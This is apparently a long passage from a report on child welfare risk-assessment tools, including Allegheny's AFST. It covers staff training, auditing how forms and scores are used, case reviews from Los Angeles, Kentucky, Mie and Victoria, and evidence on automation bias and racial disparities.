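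A single course at launch is not enough. Yoo, Watkins and colleagues (2026), in *Building and Governing AI Systems*, note that software teams revise their products continuously, so the tool a caseworker uses on any given day reflects decisions still in progress. Staff need at least a short briefing on each new version of a risk model, covering any changes to the outcome it predicts, the records it uses and its cut-offs.

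### Whether to tell staff how the model works

Allegheny County published detailed documentation of the AFST online but deliberately told its own hotline staff little about it. The tool's designers and administrators feared that staff who knew the inputs would adjust them to get the score they wanted.

Screeners choose the allegation category and list the people on the report, and both affect the score. A screener who thought a family deserved a visit could add a distant relative with a long record to raise the score. One participant in the field study, who believed that allegation types affected the score, avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when the entries might raise it unfairly.

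But that participant was adjusting the inputs despite the secrecy. Kawakami and colleagues doubted that withholding information had achieved its purpose, and they found that it led staff to distrust the tool. One staff member compared using it to religious faith.

Staff also cannot correct a score they do not understand. In one case a family scored high mainly because the father appeared on the report, although he was in jail and had no contact with the child. The screener knew this, and staff overrode the score. Someone who did not realise that the father's records counted would have had no reason to question the score.

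For a model like the AFST, the argument for openness is stronger than the argument against it, because most of the inputs come from databases that a screener cannot edit. An agency can protect the few remaining fields with a written rule about who belongs on a report, a log of every re-run and occasional checks of that log. Without such a rule, nobody can tell whether a screener who removed a father from a report was gaming the score or fixing a mistake. Staff need to know which groups of records matter most and whether each tends to raise or lower the score, but they don't need to memorise 126 weights.

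### What to teach

Training should begin with what the score predicts and over what period. The AFST predicts court-ordered removal within two years. The county's web page uses the looser word "harm", which would mislead staff.

Staff then need to know how to use a two-year prediction when deciding whether a child is safe this week. The AFST's designers meant the prediction to complement the assessment of immediate safety, but the staff Kawakami and colleagues interviewed were unsure how to combine the two. Some rejected the idea altogether. One screener argued that the agency's own involvement raises the risk of removal, since nobody else can remove a child. Training will not settle that objection, but it can give staff a working rule. For example, they could treat immediate danger described in the call as a reason to investigate at any score, and a high score without such danger as a reason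 to read the family's history before closing the report.

Staff next learn which records the score is based on and what is missing from them. The AFST includes the current allegation only as a broad category, so most of what the caller says has no effect on the score. Recent changes may not have reached the databases, and the people listed on the report may differ from those in the home. In one low-scoring case, staff chose to investigate because the caller had described worrying details about a visiting relative, whose presence the model could not take into account. In another case, a screener set aside a parent's criminal record because the parent had stayed out of trouble for ten years.

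A screener who finds a fault in the score still has to judge the report itself. Suppose the mother of four from the earlier example gets an 18 in Pittsburgh, partly because of her old drinking problem. The screener learns that she has been sober for five years and reasonably concludes that the score overstates the danger. But the neighbour has reported that an eighteen-month-old was left without an adult all evening, which deserves a visit whatever the score.

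Trainers should explain errors with counts from local cases, since few people can use an AUC in daily work. In the earlier example of 100 reported children, courts removed 6 of the 24 whom the tool rated high risk and 4 of the other 76. Highly rated children were nearly five times as likely to be removed, but most of them stayed home. Staff who remember only one of those facts will trust the tool too much or too little.

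The last topic is how to explain an override. A useful note identifies the fact that was left out of the score or weighted wrongly, where the worker learned it and why it changes the decision. For the father in jail, the note would record that his history had contributed to the score, that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and that there was no other sign of immediate danger. A note that gave only "clinical judgement" as the reason would be useless to anyone reviewing the case later. If the father should never have been on the report, the screener should also correct the report and run the score again.

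Allegheny County required staff to give written reasons when they overrode a high-risk result. Staff found the writing tedious, and some doubted that anyone used it. When administrators replied, some staff felt they were only explaining why the score had been right. An agency that wants careful notes needs someone to read and answer them, and to pass on any that reveal a fault in the model.

It also matters whether screeners rate a case before or after they see the score. In the AFST's first year, the case system locked a screener's risk and safety ratings once the screener had viewed the score. One screener wanted to be able to change them afterwards. The agency could allow this by keeping the lock and adding a second box for later changes, which would preserve a record of what the screener thought before seeing the score.

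### Different lessons for different jobs

Call screeners need the most practice with records. In the second Hornby Zeller survey, just over 60 percent said they rarely or never searched further when a score was high. Most explained that they had already searched, which is reasonable. But one said the score represented what the tool had pulled, and a screener cannot tell from a single number whose record raised it or how old that record is.

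Supervisors make the final decision quickly. The two whom Kawakami and colleagues observed got through 14 screening decisions in an hour and a half, or about six minutes each. Yoo and colleagues argue that a hurried caseworker is among the people least likely to change a default, and the AFST's high-risk and low-risk protocols are defaults. Supervisors should therefore practise with a time limit, on some cases where the default is right and others where it is wrong in either direction. They also need help with middling scores, because staff found scores from about 10 to 14 the hardest to interpret and generally disregarded them.

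Allegheny's investigators never see the score, but they deal with its effects. One supervisor screened in high-risk reports that the supervisor would have screened out, and could not easily explain why when caseworkers complained. Investigators should know that a screen-in default can send them to a family over a minor allegation, and that the visit is not evidence against the parents. Where an agency uses a points-based tool, investigators often produce the score themselves, so they need to practise on the same case files until they answer the questions the same way.

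Managers may never look at an individual score, but they see the totals. Some Allegheny staff followed scores they disagreed with because they believed managers were watching for too many overrides. Managers have to learn that a low override rate could come from accurate scores or from staff who are afraid to override them, and that they cannot tell which from the rate alone.

### Practising on old cases

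Much of this is hard to learn from slides. Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, proposed that training designers first decide what a worker should be able to do, such as recognising a case where the model is less reliable. The designers then decide how to measure that ability before they design an exercise.

The researchers sketched two exercises. In one, workers decide real past cases with the help of a score and get immediate feedback. In the other, they guess the score and find out how close they were, much as Allegheny's screeners were already doing for fun. The researchers did not plan to introduce a finished course for the AFST, partly because they expected staff to eventually ask for a different kind of tool.

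Choosing the feedback for the first exercise is hard because child welfare trainers have only proxy outcomes, whereas a trainee radiologist can compare an opinion with a later biopsy. If trainers mark answers against court-ordered removals, they teach people to imitate the model, including its weaknesses.

Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023), in *Training Towards Critical Use*, tried to avoid this by judging how people reach a decision. They define "critical use" as the ability to weigh a prediction against knowledge the model lacks. Whether someone agrees with the court doesn't reliably show how well they do this, because they can do it well and still disagree, or do it badly and agree by chance.

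To see whether practice builds this skill, they ran a randomised online experiment on screening reports of child maltreatment:

1. Novices practised making screening decisions with an AI prediction, at a faster pace than real work allows and with nothing at stake.
2. They could also read a written account of the case, which the model had not used.
3. They explained their decisions, and the researchers analysed the explanations.
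4. The researchers compared the novices' disagreements with the AI to those of experienced workers.

With practice, the novices began to disagree with the AI in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. Their explanations showed that they were using the written accounts to learn when to rely on the prediction. This is encouraging because an agency could give new staff such practice in their first weeks, rather than leaving them to learn from years of calls.

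How encouraging this result is depends on how good the experienced workers are. An earlier analysis of Allegheny's decisions gives some reason to trust them as a benchmark, because it found that staff could detect and override faulty scores. But the field study also found experienced staff with mistaken beliefs about the model, and a novice who copies them may pick up those mistakes. An online exercise also can't show whether staff would keep the habit during a busy shift with a supervisor waiting.

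### A chatbot in a court report

Training on an approved tool does not cover the tools that staff find for themselves. In December 2023 the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing in Victoria, Australia, reported a privacy incident to the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the state's privacy regulator. A child protection worker had used ChatGPT when drafting a report for the Children's Court. The case concerned a young child whose parents faced charges relating to sexual offences.

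OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) describes a court report that cited a child's doll in the parents' favour, as a sign that they had provided "age appropriate toys", when the father had used the doll for sexual purposes. The worker had also entered personal and sensitive information about the case into ChatGPT, which disclosed it to an overseas company and put it beyond the department's control.

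OVIC found that a child protection report drafted with ChatGPT downplayed the risks to the child but did not change the outcome of the case, according to iTnews' *Vic case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report*. A supervisor reading only the draft could easily have missed the problem, because a sentence about suitable toys looks normal in such a report. Only a comparison with the case file would have exposed it. Training on AI drafting therefore has to teach people to check each statement against its source, and supervisors need time to do the same.

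IDM's *Victorian agency breaches privacy through use of ChatGPT* reported that OVIC held the department responsible for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that personal information was accurate and to protect it from unauthorised disclosure. An employer therefore can't treat such an incident as one worker's lapse. Before staff start experimenting, it should at least give them written guidance on which tools they may use and which information must never go into them, and train them with examples from their own work.

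The regulator ordered the department to block ChatGPT, Meta AI, Gemini, Copilot and other generative AI tools for two years, according to HCAMag's *ChatGPT-generated report leads to GenAI ban at DFFH*. It did not rely on training to fix the problem. Parliament of Victoria's *Child protection* (2024) records a member of the state parliament questioning the Minister for Children about the order on 16 October 2024, so OVIC had issued it by then. Two years from that date ended in October 2026, so the original ban has probably expired, unless OVIC extended it or the two years started later. The department may have kept its own restrictions, and its duties to keep records accurate and protect families' information continue after the order ends.

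A block on office computers also doesn't cover workers' own phones, so staff still need the guidance. Offering them a safer tool helps. Child Welfare Information Gateway's *AI in Child Welfare* (2026), a US federal publication, describes a chatbot in the District of Columbia that answers staff questions about policy and procedure from approved documents, without using confidential case files. The chatbot could still give a wrong answer if a policy is out of date, but staff don't have to reveal a family's history to use it.

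### How to find out whether training works

There is very little evidence that this kind of training improves decisions. In each Allegheny survey, fewer than twenty people were asked how prepared they felt. The field study of 13 workers showed what people believe when they get little training, and the online experiment showed that novices can learn to disagree with an AI the way experienced workers do. None of this work measured whether trained staff made safer or fairer decisions about real children. Testing the training is optional in the ten new federal pilots.

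A proper trial of training would be difficult but possible. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a child protection experiment in which hundreds of social workers used an algorithm in real time. That experiment varied access to the tool, and a trial of training would have to vary the training as well. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, is a useful model because it separates AI help during learning from AI help on the case at hand.

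A child welfare version could have four groups. Half the staff would get a short introduction, and half would get several weeks of practice on old cases. Within each half, some would see scores on live reports and some would not. If the practice helped only people who saw scores, it would have taught them to use the tool. If it helped everyone equally, it would have made them better screeners in general, a benefit the agency could have had without buying a model.

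Agencies could show the score in some work sessions and not others. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large US county where, because of a technical constraint, the score could appear in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones. A trial could instead choose at random which sessions show the score. Training is harder to vary this way because staff retain what they learned from one session to the next. Allegheny's screeners also sit close together and discuss surprising scores, so trained staff would soon pass on what they learned to untrained colleagues. Agencies would do better to assign whole teams or offices to one course or the other.

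The number of staff is therefore the main obstacle. Allegheny makes plenty of screening decisions, but it had only 21 call screeners in 2016, and decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other. If n screeners make m decisions each, and ρ measures how alike one screener's decisions are, those decisions contain about as much information as this many independent ones:

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

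With 20 screeners, 1,000 decisions each and an assumed ρ of 0.05, the 20,000 decisions provide about as much information as 393 independent ones. Doubling the length of the trial raises that figure only to about 396, while doubling the number of screeners doubles it. One county is too small, so several would have to run the same trial together. Some of the ten federal pilots could do this if they agreed on a training course and a set of measures before they began.

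The first results could come from test files with known faults. One might include a father who has no contact with the child, another might leave out a dangerous visitor, and several should have no faults, so that people who distrust every score do badly too. Later, researchers could compare the groups on injuries and confirmed abuse among children whose reports staff screened out, and on investigations that found nothing, and should report these results separately by race. They should also repeat the test files after six months or a year, since few of Allegheny's staff could recall what they had been taught about the model.

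## Checking that the tool is completed and consulted as intended

Training can't guarantee that staff will fill in the form before they decide, or that anyone will look at the score. An agency has to check both, because otherwise it can't interpret its other findings about the tool. When a child comes to harm after a low score, the tool may have predicted badly, a worker may have entered a wrong answer, or nobody may have looked at the score. Recalibrating the tool would help only if it had predicted badly.

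Fidelity of use means how closely staff complete, time and consult a tool in the way its design assumes. An agency can measure it with four questions:

| Question | Where to look | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff complete the tool? | The form log, with the times of the report or visit and of submission | Forms on time, late and never finished |
| Were the inputs right? | A random sample of case files, which a second reader scores without seeing the first worker's answers | Forms with a wrong answer, and forms where correcting it changes the result |
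| Did the decision-maker see the result first? | The log of who opened the result, set against the time of the decision | Decisions with a viewing beforehand |
| Did staff record each override with a reason? | The recommendation and the final decision in every case | Disagreements with no override entry, and entries with no usable reason |

A predictive risk model has no form for staff to complete, but a reviewer can still check whether they use it as intended. At Allegheny County's hotline, a reviewer would count the reports for which nobody ran the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) and check whether screeners had listed the right people.

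Even a good viewing log shows only that someone had the result on a screen. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines whether caseworkers took scores into account, using verbatim transcripts of their discussions.

### The intended order of events in Kentucky

Before measuring any of this, an agency needs a written account of what should happen and when. Kentucky has one for its SDM intake tool, a checklist that hotline staff complete for every report of alleged abuse or neglect. Under the Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services' *C2.5 Completing the CPS Intake*, revised in March 2026, a call like the one about the mother of four would go through these steps:

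1. **Answers.** The worker looks for circumstances that end the assessment or call for something other than an investigation. If she finds none, she selects every maltreatment criterion that fits the allegation.
2. **Automated recommendation.** One selected criterion is enough to screen the report in. With none, the recommendation is to screen it out.
3. **Consultative decision.** This is Kentucky's current term for an override. The worker checks the manual's list of grounds for departing from the recommendation.
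4. **Final decision.** A supervisor checks the selections against the allegations and the family's history, then approves the report or sends it back for correction.

The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, a memorandum that state legislators adopted in October 2026, follows the same order. Staff then go through a similar sequence to decide how quickly to respond. If the four children are still alone and need immediate care, the deadline is four hours. If their mother has come home, it could be 24 or 48 hours, depending on the danger over the next day. To check whether the worker answered correctly, a reviewer therefore needs notes or a recording of what the neighbour said.

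The worker must complete the tool as soon as possible and by the end of her shift at the latest. That limit is sensible for a busy hotline, but a worker who decides at nine in the morning and fills in the tool at five has met it without using the tool to decide. To reveal this, the case system would have to store separate times for the answers, the recommendation and the decision.

The supervisor's power to send a report back can also hide her disagreements with the tool from auditors. Suppose she disagrees with a recommendation and returns the form, and the worker changes an answer so that the tool recommends the opposite. If the system keeps only the revised form, an auditor will find that the tool and the supervisor agreed. The worker's first answer may have been a mistake, but nobody can check unless the system keeps every version.

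These records would help Kentucky investigate its worst cases. Ladd (2026), in *Kentucky kids are dying even after officials learn they're at risk*, reported that the state screens out about half of the reports it receives, and that dozens of children with an earlier screened-out report die or nearly die each year. Some of those earlier reports may not have met the screening criteria, in which case the state should ask whether the criteria are too narrow. In other cases, a worker may have missed a criterion or a supervisor may have overridden a recommendation to investigate. Reviewers could distinguish these explanations by applying the four questions to each earlier report, but not from the number of deaths alone.

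### Late and inaccurate forms in Los Angeles

The California State Auditor's *Audit Results* (2019) covers the child welfare department of Los Angeles County, which uses SDM tools during investigations. The auditor read the files of 30 investigations and also analysed the whole department's data:

| | Safety assessments | Risk assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 48 hours after first meeting the child | 30 days after the investigation starts |
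| Missed the deadline, of 30 files | 25 | 2 |
| Inaccurate, of 30 files | 5 | 12 |
| Late across the department, 2017–18 | 18% | 16% |
| Never completed across the department, 2017–18 | 10% | 8% |

One safety assessment took 112 days, far too long to help anyone decide whether a child was in immediate danger.

The inaccurate forms are more troubling because a computer would have counted many of them as complete. Three social workers recorded that a home was safe and free of hazards without visiting it. Two others assessed a household that was not the subject of the allegation. In the risk assessments, workers left out facts in the case file, such as the age of a very young child, the results of earlier investigations or a caregiver's mental health history. On a points-based form, leaving out a risk factor usually lowers the score, so these errors make the caseload look safer overall than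 it is.

Across the department, 28 to 34 percent of safety assessments were late or missing in each of the five years the auditor examined, but 25 of the 30 in the sample missed the deadline. A random sample would almost never differ this much from the department-wide rate. The 30 investigations may have been unusually troubled, or the two counts may have defined lateness differently. The department-wide figures are the better guide to how common late forms were, but reviewing the files can uncover errors that a computer count can't detect.

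Supervisors could have caught many of the mistakes, but department policy required them only to approve an assessment before the investigation closed. Over the five years, they approved 27 percent of risk assessments after closure and never approved another 6 percent. The department had tracking reports and email alerts for supervisors, but using them was optional.

The department's director accepted the findings. A review the department had commissioned found that some social workers saw the assessments as one more bureaucratic step and did not rely on them to make decisions. The director promised new training by July 2020 and said supervisors would have to use the tracking tools.

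The auditor also wanted the department to reduce the number of social workers under each supervisor by May 2020. In October 2021, the department reported that it had promoted 74 people to supervisor since January and was still filling vacancies (California State Auditor, *Report 2018-126 Recommendation 9 Responses*, 2021). More supervisors should make careful review easier, but the file check would have to be repeated to show whether the assessments had become more accurate.

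### How many forms to check

Suppose an agency draws 200 forms at random from last quarter's cases and finds that 30 were late. The estimated share of late forms is 30 ÷ 200, or 15 percent. Another random draw would give a slightly different figure, so the agency should also calculate a 95 percent interval. For a share p in a sample of n forms, the usual approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

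Here the margin is about 5 percentage points, so the interval is about 10 to 20 percent. If the agency tolerates up to 10 percent late forms, it has probably missed its target, though perhaps only slightly.

Now suppose the agency sends everyone a reminder and finds 22 late forms among another 200 the next quarter. The rate has fallen from 15 to 11 percent, but this doesn't show that the reminder worked. Chance could explain the 4-point fall, because the margin of error on the difference between the two samples is about 6.6 points. To halve the margin on a single estimate, the agency would need four times as many forms.

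If the case system stores reliable times, the agency can count late forms across the whole caseload and use its reviewers to check accuracy, which requires reading the file. Reading files is slow, and small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. Even if the Los Angeles auditor had picked the 30 files at random, finding 12 inaccurate risk assessments would be consistent with a true error rate of about 22 to 58 percent.

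Reviewers also need to separate harmless mistakes from ones that matter. A wrong answer that doesn't change a family's moderate risk rating is a training problem. But if the mistake lowered the rating from high to moderate, the agency may have closed the case because of it, and a supervisor should review the family again immediately rather than wait for the audit report.

The sample must include families whose cases the agency closed or screened out. Cases that drew attention because a child later died should be reviewed separately, since adding them to the random sample would make the error rate look higher than it is in ordinary work.

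### Whether two workers would give the same answers

A reviewer can correct a child's age from the file, but it is harder to decide whether a worker was right to call supervision "inadequate", because two competent people may disagree. An agency can measure how much workers disagree by giving several of them the same written cases and comparing their answers.

Kentucky tested how consistently participants made intake decisions before it introduced its SDM intake tool. According to the Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services' *2020-2024 Kentucky Child and Family Services Plan Matrix*, participants using the existing practice reached the same screening decision 88 percent of the time and chose the same response time 74 percent of the time. Two people deciding by coin toss would agree on screening about 50 percent of the time, so 88 percent is fairly good if the test cases resembled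 Kentucky's usual mix. Results for the new tool also showed strong consistency in identifying allegations.

High agreement doesn't make the answers right, since a whole office can share a bad habit. When agreement is low, a family's result depends partly on who answers the phone, and a statistical tool trained on such forms will learn from those differences too. The 2020 survey showed that few of Japan's child guidance centres tried to limit such differences.

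### The 39 percent figure in Mie

Mie Prefecture's records show a different order of events from press accounts of a four-year-old girl's death in the city of Tsu. In July 2023, The Japan Times reported that she had died after the prefecture decided against temporary custody "based on an artificial intelligence assessment", and Fox News gave a similar account. According to this account, officials left the girl at home because the program had produced a figure of 39 percent and the mother seemed willing to accept advice.

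According to Mie's review committee (三重県児童虐待死亡事例等検証委員会, 2024), the girl's mother gave birth to her at home in February 2019 without having seen a doctor, then left her at a hospital's baby hatch in Kumamoto. The girl lived in residential care until March 2021, when she joined her mother and two older sisters. The child guidance centre closed her case on the day she went home.

On 8 February 2022, the girl's nursery reported bruises on both her cheeks and ears. She had told nursery staff that her mother did it. The centre should have gone to see the girl first. Instead, its staff asked the mother about the bruises at the front door, without looking at the bed and toy box where the injuries had supposedly happened. The mother listened to their advice, and they decided that guidance would be enough.

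According to Kishimoto and Kudo, the AI system produced the 39 percent figure the day after staff made their decision, about fifteen months before the girl died. This fits the login records, which contain no sign that staff checked a result on the day they decided. There was probably no result to check, because the review committee found that the centre normally got its results a day later. Staff mainly used their tablets to share photographs and notes.

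AiCAN, the company that supplies the system, replied that its software is designed to display results immediately. Both accounts could be correct if the delay came from the centre's own procedures. To find out, an investigator would need to know when staff entered the answers and when the software produced the result.

The 39 percent figure was also easy to misread. It was the share of past cases with similar answers on the prefecture's risk sheet in which staff had taken the child into custody, not the girl's chance of being harmed. Workers had also ticked "no" for things they had not checked. If they had filled in the sheet more carefully, the tool might have matched the girl with more dangerous cases and produced a higher figure, but only re-running it with corrected answers could confirm that.

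The prefecture's older written rules gave staff a clearer warning. Slides from Mie's child guidance office about introducing the AI system include part of a list of 15 signs that should make staff consider custody. The first is an injury or bruise above the neck or on the abdomen, and the girl had such bruises in February 2022. Another is losing contact with the parent or child while the centre is giving guidance, which came to apply as the centre went months without seeing her.

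She stopped attending nursery in July 2022. By December the centre knew this and the nursery had asked it to visit the home, but nobody from the centre went. On 17 May 2023 the centre recognised that it had not seen her for about ten months, and she died nine days later. Police arrested her mother on suspicion of injury resulting in death.

Kishimoto and Kudo argue that the AI became a scapegoat, which drew attention away from the people who had made the decisions. Their account is persuasive because the times rule out the story in the press. Without those times, a reader of the file would see a middling score next to a decision against custody and assume that the score had led to the decision. An agency therefore needs to record when staff made a decision, separately from the date on the form. It should also show the age of a score whenever someone opens it, since the 39 percent score had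 not been updated for more than a year when the girl died.

But the times show only that the tool did not cause the decision, not that it would have helped. The head of the child guidance centre testified that 39 percent had felt about right to experts at the time, so staff who had seen it might have felt more confident in the decision they were already making. The review committee nevertheless recommended more use of AI, with a more convenient system, further training and practice on real cases. The prefecture's plan to prevent another death included making sure that staff check the AI's risk assessment. Kishimoto and Kudo also note that the committee's five members did not seem to include an AI specialist.

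The other changes have a clearer connection to what went wrong. Mie Prefecture's annual report on child abuse, *「子どもを虐待から守る条例」第27条に基づく年次報告書* (三重県, 2024), described a new rule for children who do not attend nursery or school. Someone must now see them in person at least once a month. Some cases had previously needed a check only every three months. Staff must also reassess risk when a family's circumstances change, including when a child is absent without a clear reason. Before, they did this only when considering an emergency visit or custody. Under these rules, somebody should have gone to see the girl in the summer of 2022, whatever figure the AI had produced. The prefecture was still running the AI system in all its centres when it published the report.

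### Filling in the form to fit the decision

Staff can also choose to put off a form because they don't expect it to help. Gillingham and Humphreys (2009), in *Child Protection Practitioners and Decision-Making Tools*, observed how staff in Queensland used four SDM tools for intake and investigation. Staff did not use the tools as the designers had intended, and the tools tended to hinder staff in developing expertise.

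Gillingham looked more closely at one of the Queensland tools, the Family Risk Evaluation Tool, and found that practitioners did not use it to help them decide, so it failed to direct services to the children who most needed them. Staff saw it as "just another form to fill in", much the same attitude that the director in Los Angeles described in 2019. The Queensland Government's policy *Structured Decision Making* (2025), in force since April 2025, lists a safety assessment and two assessments of strengths and needs among its forms, but no family risk evaluation.

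A worker who has already decided, and needs a completed form for the file, can choose the answers that lead to the same conclusion. The form may then be complete and on time, with a result that matches the decision perfectly. An agency that measures only completion and agreement would mistake this for excellent use. Several checks can help to expose it:

- **Changes after the result appears.** The edit log may show workers going back to alter answers, especially where the change moves a family across a cut-off.
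- **Scores bunched beside a cut-off.** On the South Australian form, a family is at high risk from 5 points. If hundreds of families score 4 and hardly any score 5, staff may be adjusting answers to avoid the high rating.
- **Errors in one direction.** When a second reader scores the same files, honest mistakes should sometimes contradict the worker's decision. If nearly all of them support it, the worker probably decided first.

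None of these proves misconduct. A worker may rightly change an answer because a doctor has just called back with new information. Reviewers have to read the notes around the change before they accuse anyone.

The agency's own rules may also be why staff don't use a tool as intended. *What Counts?* (Bosk, 2016) set out to study the intended and unintended uses of SDM. *The Goldilocks Problem* (2020), co-written by Bosk, compares how two states set policy for the SDM risk assessment. It attributes the differences in use to the tool's design and state policy rather than to individual workers. The assessment combines a statistical score with professional judgement but comes with very little guidance on what to do when they conflict, so each state makes its own rules.

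Override rules can give workers a reason to enter wrong answers. On the old New South Wales form, a worker who believed that a long-resolved drinking problem had made a mother look dangerous had no official way to lower the risk level. The worker could have lowered it by leaving the box for the drinking problem blank. If an agency finds many wrong answers of this kind, it should consider changing the override rule before it orders more training.

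### Finding overrides that nobody recorded

An override log contains only the disagreements that staff chose to enter, so the agency has to compare the recommendation with the final decision in every case to find the rest. In New South Wales, the override data were missing.

A log of individual overrides would probably have missed a conflict between the tool and department policy in Los Angeles. The auditor found three investigations in which the allegation was inconclusive but the family's risk was high or very high. SDM guidelines recommended opening a case for services, but department policy allowed this only when the investigator had substantiated the allegation. Social workers therefore closed all three, and the department later received new allegations about the children in two of them. Management had in effect overridden the tool in advance for every family in that position.

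Recorded reasons can also mislead. In Mie, the review committee found that staff had not properly explained why they left the girl at home, although the back of the risk sheet had boxes for this. The committee wanted staff to record objective grounds and a plan for reassessing the child whenever they decide against custody.

Kishimoto and Kudo point out that Japanese centres often cannot take a child into custody, even when the risk score is high, because there is no space. The prefecture's two temporary shelters had room for only 35 children. If a worker overrides the score for lack of space but writes that the mother was cooperative, anyone reviewing the override will conclude that the score was too high. The form needs a separate box for "no place available". Managers may not like how often staff tick it, but they would learn that they need more beds, a shortage that changing the tool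 cannot fix.

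## What happens to decisions when workers see a score

Agencies that use predictive risk models usually defend them by pointing out that a person makes the decision. This protects families only if that person notices when a score is wrong and is willing to overrule it. Staff may follow a score even when other information they have contradicts it (automation bias). They may also ignore useful scores because they have seen the tool make mistakes (algorithm aversion). Researchers had an unusual chance to look for both in Allegheny County, where the AFST displayed some wrong scores for a time.

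### A fault that put wrong scores on the screen

The AFST queries the county's databases when a screener runs it. After the launch in August 2016, some of these queries wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long history could look like one with none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores screeners saw with scores recalculated from corrected records. Some mismatches had an ordinary cause, such as a different person being listed as the alleged perpetrator after the screener ran the tool.

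Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some errors were large enough to change whether a report was labelled "mandatory screen-in". At the time, a report got this label if its score for predicted risk of removal was 18 or more. Staff could still screen out a labelled report if a supervisor approved.

The analysis covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. It excluded reports that the county had to investigate by law and reports about families already under investigation, because screeners had no choice to make about them.

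| What the screener saw | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| A score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Any other score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |
| A mandatory label, whether right or wrong | 66% |
| A mandatory label that should not have been there | 57% |

Screeners were very good at compensating for scores that were too low. Reports that should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score appeared, even if it was more than 12 points too low. Investigators' later decisions suggest that the screeners chose well. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

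Staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They still investigated 57 percent of families mistakenly given a mandatory label, though they would have visited some of these families anyway. Below the top band, staff showed no clear sign of treating an inflated score differently from a correct one.

Staff who never looked at the score could have produced much the same pattern, so it doesn't show that they detected the errors. They had the caller's account and the family's real history, and the correct score came from that same history. But they can't have ignored the tool completely. The screen-in rate for reports whose correct score earned the mandatory label rose from 58 percent before the launch to 71 percent after it, while the overall rate stayed at about 45 percent. Most likely, staff gave the score some weight and gave the records more.

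Checking a score against the records requires staff who can read them. Allegheny's screeners in 2016 and 2017 could open the original files, and many had learned to screen without a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, reports that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived. Hotlines have high turnover, so a safeguard that worked in the first year may weaken as senior workers leave.

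Staff can also correct individual decisions without finding the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought staff might have found it if the screen had displayed the values behind the score. But they also worried that a neat summary would discourage staff from opening the original records, and that more of the underestimates would then have got through.

### Whether overrides make decisions fairer

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the decisions Allegheny's staff had made with those the AFST would have produced on its own, to see whether staff also reduced racial gaps. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), the study found that the AFST's predicted decisions were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding erroneous ones.

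Jenkins and Tilbury (2024) object that the racial gap narrowed largely because staff missed more cases among white children, and that the decisions were less accurate overall. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a tool alone would miss 40 percent of the Black children whom courts later remove and 30 percent of the white children. If staff using the tool miss 42 percent and 41 percent respectively, they cut the gap from ten points to one by missing more children of both races.

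Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, raise a different objection, that the comparison is with the AFST deciding alone, which Allegheny County never intended and nobody ran. They are right, but the comparison is still useful as a warning about what could happen if staff began to follow every score. A county can't use it to decide whether to adopt a model, because the alternative to adopting one is staff working without a score.

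### Before and after the AFST

Allegheny's screeners had no risk assessment tool before the AFST. They sent investigators to nearly half of the families at lowest risk and turned away a quarter of the reports at highest risk, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The county has published several studies of what changed after the tool was introduced.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, of Stanford University, evaluated the tool twice. In the first evaluation, they looked for a shift in trends when the tool launched. The county describes the second in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]*. It compared about 31,000 children, most of them reported between January 2015 and July 2016, with about 20,000 reported between October 2019 and March 2021. The evaluators also followed children in abuse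 reports that the county must always investigate. The tool plays no part in those decisions, so a change that also appears among these children probably has another cause.

| Outcome | Reports screened with the AFST | Reports the county must investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Up 2 percentage points | Always investigated |
| Case opened after an investigation | Down 20% | Down 18.4% |
| New report within six months | Down, except in the highest-risk group | Up |
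| Removal within six months | Down | Down less, and possibly by chance |

Case openings fell 20 percent in the AFST's own reports, but they fell by nearly the same amount where nobody used the tool. A simple before-and-after comparison could therefore have misled an evaluator into crediting the tool for the fall, or blaming it.

The summary reports that the gap between Black and white children narrowed by 32 percent for investigations, 92 percent for case openings and 100 percent for removals. Only the change in case openings was statistically significant, so the evidence that the removal gap disappeared is only suggestive.

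These results are often quoted alongside a fall in the Black-white gap in removals among screened-in reports, from 4.3 to 1.2 percentage points. That figure comes from an earlier version of the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, not from Stanford. The version published in July 2026 reports a reduction of 1.7 points, or 48 percent, compared with 73 percent in the earlier version. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one covered only screened-in reports and the later one appears to cover screened-out reports too, but an agency quoting this research should use the published result.

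Rittenhouse and colleagues used 79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019, about half of them involving a Black child. Their basic calculation is

effect on the gap = (Black rate after − Black rate before) − (white rate after − white rate before)

Before Allegheny County adopted the AFST, reports involving Black children were about 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Most of the change came from reports with high scores, where the county's protocol makes investigation the default, so that default may have mattered more than the score itself.

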